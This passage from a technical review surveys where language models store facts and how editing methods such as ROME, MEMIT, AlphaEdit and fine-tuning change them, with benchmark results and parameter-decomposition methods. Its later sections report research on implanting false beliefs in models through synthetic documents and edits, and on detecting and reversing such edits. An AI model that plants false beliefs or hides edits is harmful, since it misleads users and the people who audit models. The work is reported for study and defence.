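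(a·o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

to the stream. Here W₁ and b₁ are the parts of W and b that belong to the first head, and so on. Setting b to zero for every head outside the chosen set limits the edit to the chosen heads. As a benchmark, the researchers allowed the edit to use every head in the model.

The best edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as this benchmark, but the best edits at random sets of 16 heads often did too, so the result is not strong evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that matched the benchmark, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

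The edits were less local than they seem. Although b is zero outside the chosen heads, a is not, so the strength of an edit can depend on the output of every head in the same layer. An edit to a random head might therefore use information from other heads. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and edits at many sites might improve it by making the model more cautious in general. A single fact could be harder to change from a random site.

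The single-head results also show that heads are not interchangeable, since 19 of the 24 fell short of the benchmark. But if the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would meet it, too many to call any one of them the location of truthfulness.

The same problem affects Dai and colleagues' comparison between editing knowledge neurons and editing random ones. They changed only outgoing weights, which has no effect when a neuron's activation is zero and little effect when it is small. Their method selects neurons that are active on the prompt, but many random neurons are inactive on it. A fairer comparison would also allow changes to the random neurons' incoming weights, which can make an inactive neuron active.

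### Recall in several stages

Edits can work at many sites partly because recalling a fact takes several steps. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers first enrich the subject, adding properties of Ireland to the vector at "Ireland". Later work adds two roles for attention heads. Relation heads attend to words such as "capital" and pass on what kind of answer the prompt requires. Mover heads carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

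Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for these steps in GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, and removed the connections between them one at a time. A connection e gets the score

S(e) = log P(answer, with e) − log P(answer, without e)

and the researchers discarded it permanently if the score was below a threshold. The connections that remain form a knowledge circuit.

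Researchers built circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium. On the facts used to find the circuits, the circuits alone placed the correct answer among their top ten predictions 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Some circuits still failed on new examples. The circuit for the colour of the inside of a fruit scored 13%, compared with 93% for the full model.

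For the prompt "The official language of France is", Yao and colleagues found a relation head whose output favoured words such as "language", and a mover head that attended to "France". The mover head's output already favoured "French", so the head seems to extract the answer from the enriched representation of the subject instead of copying the country's name. A feed-forward layer then combined the outputs of these heads, and "French" became the top prediction. Several later heads increased its probability further.

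An edit can change a model's answer without changing the weights that supplied the original one. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each add 2 units of support for "Dublin" at the word "Ireland", and a mover head in layer 15 passes on whichever answer has the most support. An edit that makes layer 3 add 6 units for "Cork" changes the answer, because Cork then leads by 6 to 4. Adding the 6 units at layer 10 works equally well. Both edits leave the weights behind "Dublin" unchanged, and undoing either one restores the old answer. A real edit at layer 3 would also change the input to layers 5 and 6, which might strengthen or weaken its effect.

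After layer 15, adding support for "Cork" at the "Ireland" token is too late to affect the answer, unless another attention head still reads from that position. An edit could instead add this support at the last token of the prompt, but that bypasses the subject and may work poorly in other sentences, as Meng and colleagues found when they edited late attention weights.

Yao and colleagues observed this kind of override after editing GPT-2. One mover head had passed on the word "controller" from a product's name, but after a ROME edit changed the product's maker to Intel, the head passed on "Intel" instead. Fine-tuning the first feed-forward layer made that layer favour "Intel" so strongly that it dominated all later computation. Both edits also led the model to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. The researchers suggest that edits may add a signal to the circuit rather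 than alter what the model has stored.

Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers can store a fact and some of them happen to do so, which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a given fact. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at one middle layer is not evidence that the original fact was stored there. Both groups also cite the same 2021 study of rearranged layers, Meng and colleagues for the finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference, and Hase and colleagues to show that arbitrary swaps cause great damage. Both could be true if swapping neighbouring layers is mostly harmless and swapping distant ones is not.

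### Do located sites stay in place?

A component that matters now may matter less after further training. Some methods first locate the components responsible for a task and then train only those, which assumes that the same components will remain the important ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption by tracking circuits, whose components were individual weight matrices, as they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

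A circuit's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the causal effects of its connections. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards, the drift is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. In the experiments, circuits drifted even when the model answered every training example correctly from the start.

Circuits for factual tasks drifted less than circuits for skills such as continuing a repeated pattern. Drift in the feed-forward components was 0.46 and 0.41 (in units of 10⁻⁵) on two factual datasets, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 on two pattern-based tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that knowledge is more firmly fixed in feed-forward layers because they have so many parameters. Some of the measured drift may come from the search for circuits, since circuits found from different samples of the same data did not fully match.

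To test whether the located components were useful, the researchers compared fine-tuning every component, 800 located components, and 800 random components with the same balance of attention and feed-forward matrices. On arithmetic, training a subset worked better than training everything, but training the located components did not work substantially better than training the random ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights.

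They also tried to make a model forget either biological knowledge that could be misused (WMDP-Bio) or the skill of continuing repeated patterns, while preserving its accuracy on general science questions. They measured forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the target task.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Science accuracy | Feed-forward drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.57 |
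| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.96 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.74 |
| Repeated patterns | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 0.89 |
| Repeated patterns | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.05 |
| Repeated patterns | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.11 |

Choosing located components over random ones improved the forgetting of biology by 2 points and of repeated patterns by 0.3 points. This fits the idea that located sites remain useful for longer when the task involves knowledge, but both differences are small and the comparison covers only two targets.

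For arithmetic, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model without restrictions, located components in that copy, and then trained those components in the original model. This worked better than training the components they had located before fine-tuning. The method is impractical because it requires training the model once to learn which parts to train, but the result suggests that the choice of components can matter if the localization is up to date. A single ROME edit changes the weights in one step, so drift is less of a concern. Drift matters more for a long series of edits, or when an edited model is trained further.

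### What would support a storage claim?

These results don't rule out that a model stores a particular fact in a particular place. To support such a claim, an experimenter would need to compare edits at the proposed site with edits at other sites, using the same number of weights, the same limit on the size of the change and the same effort to find the best edit. Wang and Veitch come close to this when they compare selected and random sets of 16 heads. Their single-head edits are harder to compare with the benchmark because the learning rate was 20 times as high, which may have allowed larger changes.

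Giving each site an equal edit budget is not enough for a fair comparison if the output is more sensitive to one site than another. In the two-weight model, suppose an edit may change one weight by at most 2. Raising w₁ from 2 to 4 increases the output to 12, while raising w₂ from 3 to 5 increases it only to 10. The first weight looks like the better site only because the model multiplies it by a larger number.

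Comparing edits to several facts can help test whether tracing has found where the model stores them. Suppose tracing points to layer 6 for Ireland's capital and layer 17 for France's. If those are the storage locations, each fact should be easier to edit at its own layer than at the other's. If layer 6 is better for both, it may simply be an easy layer to edit. The budget also has to be tight enough for some edits to fail, since a method that scores above 96% at almost every layer cannot show this difference.

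Hase and colleagues' experiments with constrained fine-tuning are close to this test, because the method sets the same limit on the change to each weight at every layer. The choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite scores for single-layer edits, and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than the ROME results are, although a different localisation method might still pass the test.

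Some uses of localisation require even more. Wang and Veitch give the example of monitoring a model's truthfulness by examining a small set of heads. This works only if those heads visibly change whenever the model becomes untruthful, but they found that edits to unrelated heads could change its truthfulness just as effectively.

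## How well do edits hold up outside their benchmarks?

Most of the success rates reported so far come from short prompts that closely resemble the edit. An edit that passes such a test may have changed what the model knows, or only how it completes a few sentences. Harder tests can help distinguish these cases, and some also provide evidence about whether the edited site stored the original fact.

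### What should follow from a changed fact

Suppose an edit changes Ireland's capital from Dublin to Cork. A model that had learned this as a fact should also say that the river flowing through Ireland's capital is the Lee, not the Liffey. Answering takes two steps, or hops, from Ireland to Cork and then from Cork to the Lee. The MQuAKE benchmark (Zhong and others, 2023) consists of multi-hop questions like this one. RippleEdits (Cohen and others) tests more broadly for "ripple effects", the changes to related facts that should follow from an edit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that editing methods were unreliable on multi-hop questions and generally failed to produce ripple effects.

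Ye and colleagues argue that we should expect such failures, because an edit request specifies the answer to only one kind of prompt. Many weight changes satisfy the request but give different answers to the question about the river. In the two-weight model from the previous section, raising w₁ from 2 to 4 had the same effect on the output as raising w₂ from 3 to 6. If a second output, z = 5w₁x, depends only on the first weight, then for x = 1 the first edit raises z from 10 to 20, while the second leaves it at 10. Testing an edit's consequences can therefore distinguish edits that look identical on the edited prompt, but it still cannot show which weight held the original fact.

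Edited models often give the new answer to other questions about the same subject. A model edited to say that Ireland's capital is Cork, for example, might also answer "Cork" when asked for the country's president. Ye and colleagues measured this after MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen3.5 (9 billion). When the prompt named the edited subject but asked about a different relation, the edited models preferred the new answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. The unedited Llama and Mistral models did so in about 2%. When the prompt kept the relation but changed the subject, the edited models did so in 18% to 21%.

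This is evidence against treating a successful edit as the discovery of a stored triple. If MEMIT had found and replaced the entry (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the model's answers about Ireland's president should not have changed. The results are consistent with how MEMIT and ROME choose their key, which represents the subject but not the relation.

However, some of the damage comes from how researchers compute the edit. Most locate-then-edit methods search for the new value vector with a learning rate of 0.5 and then shrink the result if it is too large, which leaves vectors of abnormal size. When Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01, the vectors returned to the normal range. MEMIT then did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a version with extra constraints meant to reduce this kind of overfitting. The edit site stayed the same, so a badly behaved edit is not by itself evidence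 that the site was wrong.

Edits also look better when the model can write out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked edited models multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages. They had another language model score the replies for agreement with the new fact, then converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 |
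| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 |

ROME scored 65.8 on Qwen3.5, where most replies were either fully right (57%) or fully wrong (24%). MEMIT's scores rose with the model's general ability, from about 47 on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 60 on Qwen3.5.

These scores show that a model can use an edited answer in further reasoning, which makes editing more useful than the earlier benchmarks suggested. They are weaker evidence that the fact itself has changed. In 81% of its correct answers, the ROME-edited Qwen3.5 worked through the hops in order. The first hop is almost the same question that the edit targeted, and once the model has written that Ireland's capital is Cork, it only needs to know which river flows through Cork.

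### Supplying the answer during the test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct a model's real mistakes. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered incorrectly and edited in the right answers one at a time, returning to the original model before each edit.

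They found that the usual way of scoring edits, called teacher forcing, gives the model part of the answer. The evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name treated as one token. If the edited model would begin its answer with "Marie", in normal use it would probably continue with "Curie" and be wrong. In a teacher-forced test, the evaluator marks "Marie" wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", so the model can predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two out of three.

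The usual tests are lenient in three other ways. They repeat the prompt used for the edit without adding instructions, cut off the output at the length of the target answer, and give credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues instead added instructions, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer as right or wrong. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit. The ROME figures are for a corrected version called R-ROME, and WISE keeps edits in a side memory.

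| Method | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Rephrasings, usual test | Rephrasings, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.966 | 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.328 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.744 | 0.411 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.791 | 0.450 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.877 | 0.122 |

Little of this drop comes from the questions themselves, because scores also fell sharply on the older benchmarks. On zsRE, the average score across methods and models fell from 0.956 in the usual test to 0.438 in the realistic one.

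Further experiments on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), using 3,000 QAEdit questions, separate the effects of the four changes. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 |
| Instructions added | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 |
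| No credit for partial matches | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 |
| Model decides when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by about 23. The exact drops depend on the order in which the changes are made. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated Röntgen's name several times, and another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

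A model that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" has clearly learned the new answer, so this failure reveals little about where the old one was stored. The lenient scoring matters more when comparing edit sites, because if almost every edit scores above 0.9, a benchmark cannot show that one layer is better than another. Hase and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with ROME.

### Why repeated edits destroy a model

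Someone who maintains a model would need to keep editing it as facts change. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to Llama-2-7b-chat one after another, realistic reliability fell to 0.001 for ROME and 0.002 for MEMIT. Fine-tuning had a reliability of 0.531, but scored only 0.072 on unrelated questions. In a smaller trial, they used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated as more batches were added, and later edits were less successful from the start.

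Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the collapse to growth in the edited weights. A MEMIT-style edit number t changes the weight matrix by

W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ (C₀ + k_t k_tᵀ)⁻¹

where k_t is the key for the new fact, r_t is the change needed in the layer's output, and C₀ represents the keys of ordinary text. Nothing in this formula refers to earlier edits. A new edit can therefore undo them, and the changes to the weights can add up without limit.

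*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method that confines each edit to directions that old keys do not use, known as their null space. If the columns of K₀ are the old keys, the method uses a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. Then for any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

and the layer's outputs for the old keys stay the same.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, W copies its input, and ordinary text activates only the first neuron. The old key is then (1, 0), and P keeps only the second coordinate of a vector. A new fact has the key (1, 1), and the layer should output (3, 1) for it. Adding [[0, 2], [0, 0]] to W achieves this, and the output for the old key is still (1, 0).

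Suppose we now add a second fact, whose key (2, 1) should return (0, 1). Only the second neuron is free, so this edit must reuse it, by adding [[0, −4], [0, 0]]. The second fact's key now returns the right value and the old key's output is unchanged, but the first fact's key returns (−1, 1) instead of (3, 1).

Projection protects the original knowledge but not earlier edits, so AlphaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix it inverts, which makes later edits avoid them where possible. In practice, projection also protects the original knowledge imperfectly. Ordinary text uses almost every direction to some extent, so the method has to treat the least-used directions as free.

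Liu and colleagues compared how far the weights can grow under three kinds of update. In one kind, each edit ignores the earlier ones, so every step can be equally large and the limit on total growth rises in proportion to the number of edits. In another, the method takes earlier keys into account, so the matrix it inverts grows with each edit and the steps shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After t edits, these steps add up to at most 1 + log t, which is about 10 times the first step after 10,000 edits.

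The third kind reproduces the result of a single batch calculation over all the edits so far. With equal weight on old and new associations, their formula can be rearranged as

W_t = W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ A_t⁻¹

where A_t combines C₀ with the keys of every edit up to t, and v_t is a target computed with the original model. The bracket contains only the part of the target that the current weights do not already supply. Growth now has a fixed limit, because the total change is the ratio of two sums that both grow in proportion to the number of edits.

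These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the keys and required changes stay bounded. Near collapse they do not, because both grow along with the weights. The measured order was nevertheless the same. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 one CounterFact statement at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. Their own version of MEMIT, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had these results:

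| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Rephrasings | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Editing preserved general ability, but the third row does not fit the paper's description of high performance on all three editing measures. The low scores on unrelated prompts could reflect real damage or a strict test, and it is hard to tell which without the unedited model's score. The equivalence with batch editing is also exact only when edits to one layer do not affect the targets for the next, and in the original MEMIT they do.

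Batch and sequential editing change the same layers and differ mainly in how they calculate the update, so collapse is weak evidence that those layers are the wrong place for facts. It does count against picturing a layer as a table of separate entries, because an entry in such a table could be replaced any number of times without harming the others.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

Most editing papers treat fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares several authors with QAEdit, attributes fine-tuning's poor record to the way those papers implemented it. The usual baseline trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves on and never returns, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole set of examples several times.

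They compared the two on 1,000 zsRE edits, updating the weights after each example in both cases. "General ability" is an average over standard tests of other skills.

| Model | Order | Edited questions | Rephrasings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 | Breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 |
| Mistral | Depth-first | 41.1% | 24.6% | 18.1 |
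| Mistral | Breadth-first | 100.0% | 83.5% | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Depth-first | 58.7% | 34.6% | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Breadth-first | 99.8% | 77.6% | 34.3 |

To see why the order mattered, Yang and colleagues divided the edits to Llama 3 into five groups. After depth-first training on all five, success was 51% on the first group and 96% on the last. After five breadth-first passes, it was between 97% and 99% on every group. Updating on several examples at a time also greatly reduced the harm to general ability. They report that the finished method, LocFT-BF, beat the best earlier editors by an average of 33.72% in editing success and could sustain 100,000 edits.

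The comparison is somewhat unequal because breadth-first training revisits every edit, whereas ROME and MEMIT process each one only once. If facts arrive one at a time, fine-tuning has to run again on all the facts collected so far, though Yang and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT has a similar advantage because it keeps a summary of all earlier keys. In both cases, much of the improvement comes from handling the edits together.

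Their search for the best place to fine-tune bears more directly on where facts are stored. In each of Llama 3's 32 layers, they tried training the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, and two of the feed-forward matrices separately, for a total of 160 locations. Across the three models, training at nearly any location made almost all the edits succeed. This is a serious problem for inferring that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds, because the same reasoning would place each fact nearly everywhere in the model.

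The locations did differ on the other measures. Edits carried over to rephrasings best when made in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The models kept the most general ability when the researchers trained a single feed-forward matrix, especially in later layers. The early peak overlaps with the layers that MEMIT usually edits in Llama 3, so those layers may be good places to write a fact that should hold across many wordings. But for the final method, the researchers chose layer 22 in Llama 3 and layer 6 in Qwen2.5, mainly because editing those layers did the least harm to other abilities.

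### How deeply does a model accept a new fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models treat an implanted claim like something they learned in their original training. They call this belief depth and measure it by the model's behaviour and activations. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

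- a system prompt asserting the claim, chosen as the most effective of 20
- AlphaEdit, with the claim broken up into single-sentence edits
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

Slocum and colleagues tested models edited to treat false claims as true, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked these models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate its maintenance budget. They then challenged the models, for example by telling them that their training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

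Prompting influenced the model's answers to indirect questions, but the effect often disappeared under pressure. Synthetic documents did well on both tests, except with the most implausible claims. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without making the model's other answers consistent with it.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it was designed for short facts with a clear subject and object, not for stories several paragraphs long. Training on synthetic documents also uses far more text, about 20 million tokens per claim. Even so, the result shows that a model can complete an edited sentence correctly without treating the claim as true in other contexts.

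How far a new fact spreads can depend on the content of the training text, not just on the edited site. In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and the training method the same, but varied how much the documents differed from one another. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones.

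They also used probes trained to distinguish true from false statements. In both the prompted models and those trained on documents, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting changes no weights, so this result cannot show that a claim has entered a model's stored knowledge. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers trained probes to find false claims among implanted and ordinary ones. These probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the claims came from synthetic documents, the probes missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

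### Recovering the old answer

If an edit replaced a fact, the original answer should be difficult to recover from the edited model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover it without the original weights or any information about the edit. They wanted to defend against people who use editing to plant misinformation.

Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size:

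W′ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds a single rank-one matrix, which has to be strong to override the old answer, so it should show up among the largest components of the edited matrix. Suppose the original matrix has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 to the 1. The largest component is now 11, and deleting it leaves 3, 2 and 0, which is close to the original.

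Youssef and colleagues applied this to 310 ROME edits in each of four models, deleting up to 15 of the largest parts. The table gives the results for whichever number of deletions recovered the most original answers. An answer counts as recovered if the next token matches the original model's.

| Model | Parts deleted | Original answer recovered | Edited answer remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
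| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT-2 XL, deleting only the largest part of the matrix recovered 87% of the answers, because that part was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several parts, and deleting one recovered only 5%. The reversal did not harm Llama 3's performance on six standard language tests.

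These rates measure how often the reversed model agrees with the original model, not how often it recovers a true fact. For the prompt "Last Comic Standing was released on", the original GPT-2 XL continued with "DVD", and the reversal counted as a success because the reversed model did the same. Some recovered answers therefore did not state the fact that the edit was meant to replace.

The edited weights also reveal the inserted answer. Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of the model to name the new answer from an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 edited matrices, it named the answer for 91% to 99% of new edits, depending on the model, and for 87% to nearly 100% when the relation was also new. This method requires examples of edits with known answers. A simpler check for whether a model has been edited is to delete the largest parts of the matrix one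 by one and count how many different continuations the model gives for ordinary text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 continuations with the original weights and 2.46 after an edit.

That the old answer can be recovered shows that ROME usually overrides information without erasing it. This fits the earlier finding that a mover head passed on the new answer after an edit. But recovering the answer does not show where the old information is stored. ROME adds its change to the existing matrix, so subtracting exactly that change would restore the original model whether the fact was stored in that matrix or elsewhere. As with SERAC, anyone who has the weights may therefore be able to recover private information after a ROME edit.

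## Can the weights themselves be split into separate mechanisms?

Youssef and colleagues reversed edits by splitting a weight matrix into rank-one parts and deleting the largest. Parts chosen by size may not have separate functions, because the split doesn't account for what later layers do with each part's output. Parameter decomposition also writes the weights as a sum of simpler parts, but it trains the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Researchers can then attribute behaviour to these parts without assuming that the right units are neurons or layers.

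In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with a stored fact. A network might store the knowledge that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. If we write all of the network's weights as one long vector, that knowledge could still correspond to a single vector with the same number of entries. Removing this vector from the weights would change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but not on others. This is a thought experiment, and most of the evidence so far concerns other behaviours.

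### Decomposing weights or activations

Most attempts to find better units start from activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using many more units than the layer has but activating only a few at a time. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers.

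Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the most recent work on parameter decomposition, argues that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. A transcoder also replaces the original layer with a different kind of network, which may produce a similar output in another way. Someone who finds an interesting unit in a transcoder still doesn't know which of the model's own weights to change.

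The parts in a parameter decomposition add up to the original weights, so removing one is a well-defined change to the model. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, just as 10 is both 7 + 3 and 12 − 2, so the result depends on the criteria for choosing the parts.

### From whole-model parts to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues proposed three criteria for splitting the weights into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each part should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and uses low-rank matrices.

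Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the weights matters for an input. It then runs the model with only the k highest-scoring parts and trains those parts to reproduce the original output. In tests on three small artificial networks with known mechanisms, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One network had features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers.

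*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three obstacles to using APD on larger models. Each part is as large as the whole model, so 1,000 parts take 1,000 times the memory. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradient-based estimates of the effect of removing a part can also be wrong, as in the earlier example where a neuron supplied most of the probability of "Dublin" despite having a small gradient.

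Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix separately:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. For an incoming vector h, subcomponent c computes the dot product V_c·h and adds U_c, scaled by that number, to the output. It therefore reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. A neuron's outgoing weights are a special case in which V_c has only one non-zero entry, and a ROME edit adds one new rank-one matrix to the weights.

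For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, each piece takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full copy takes about 2.4 million. SPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

SPD also removes the need to choose k. For each piece, it trains a small network to predict the piece's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, it multiplies the piece by a random mask

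m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. If the importance is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. Training rewards the masked model for reproducing the original output and penalises importance values above zero, so a piece should keep a high value only if removing it does harm.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones. All of these were toy models, and SPD split each matrix separately, so the researchers had to group related pieces themselves.

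### Why removing everything at once is not enough

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one pieces and importance values but applies a stricter test of whether a piece is unimportant.

A simple test would remove all the supposedly unimportant pieces together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose the rest of the model gives "Dublin" a lead of 2 points over "London", piece A adds 3 to that lead, and piece B subtracts 3:

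| Pieces present | Lead of "Dublin" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | −1 |

Removing both A and B changes nothing, so the simple test would allow both to count as unimportant, even though removing A alone switches the answer to "London". VPD requires the output to stay nearly the same when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination, in whole or in part, so both A and B have to count as important.

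But if either of two pieces can produce the same output alone, marking only one as important satisfies the rule, because the output stays the same whatever happens to the other. The list of important pieces could then omit a backup copy of a fact.

### Searching for harmful combinations

No computer can test every combination of thousands of pieces. SPD samples combinations at random, so it can miss the harmful ones. Suppose a model has 100 supposedly unimportant pieces, of which 50 add 0.1 to the score for an answer and 50 subtract 0.1. If each has a random mask between 0 and 1, the total typically shifts by only about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. Removing exactly the 50 negative pieces shifts it by 5.

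VPD looks for such combinations deliberately. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the masks, within the ranges that the importance values allow, so that the masked model's output differs as much as possible from the original. Training then changes the pieces and importance values to reduce that difference. The full training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in output under masks chosen to do damage |
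| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | importance values above zero |
| Frequency minimality | pieces that are important on many inputs |
| Delta size | any part of the original weights that the pieces leave out |

The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to SPD. The frequency term is needed because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms read from different directions V₁ and V₂ but write to the same direction U, their sum U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ also has rank one.

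To discourage such combinations, the penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency. Suppose the penalty is the frequency raised to the power 1.1. A combined piece that matters on 20% of inputs then has a penalty of about 0.170, while two separate pieces that matter on 10% each have a total penalty of about 0.159, so training favours the separate pieces.

The delta term is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces. VPD keeps it as an extra component, so the total always equals the original weights, and trains it to be small and unimportant.

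### The pieces of a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which the researchers had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 pieces, but left out the embedding matrices, which contain more than half of the parameters. Training used only about 10,000 of the pieces. On average, 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%, were important at each token position.

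The next table shows how well the model predicts new text with different masks and without the delta component. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

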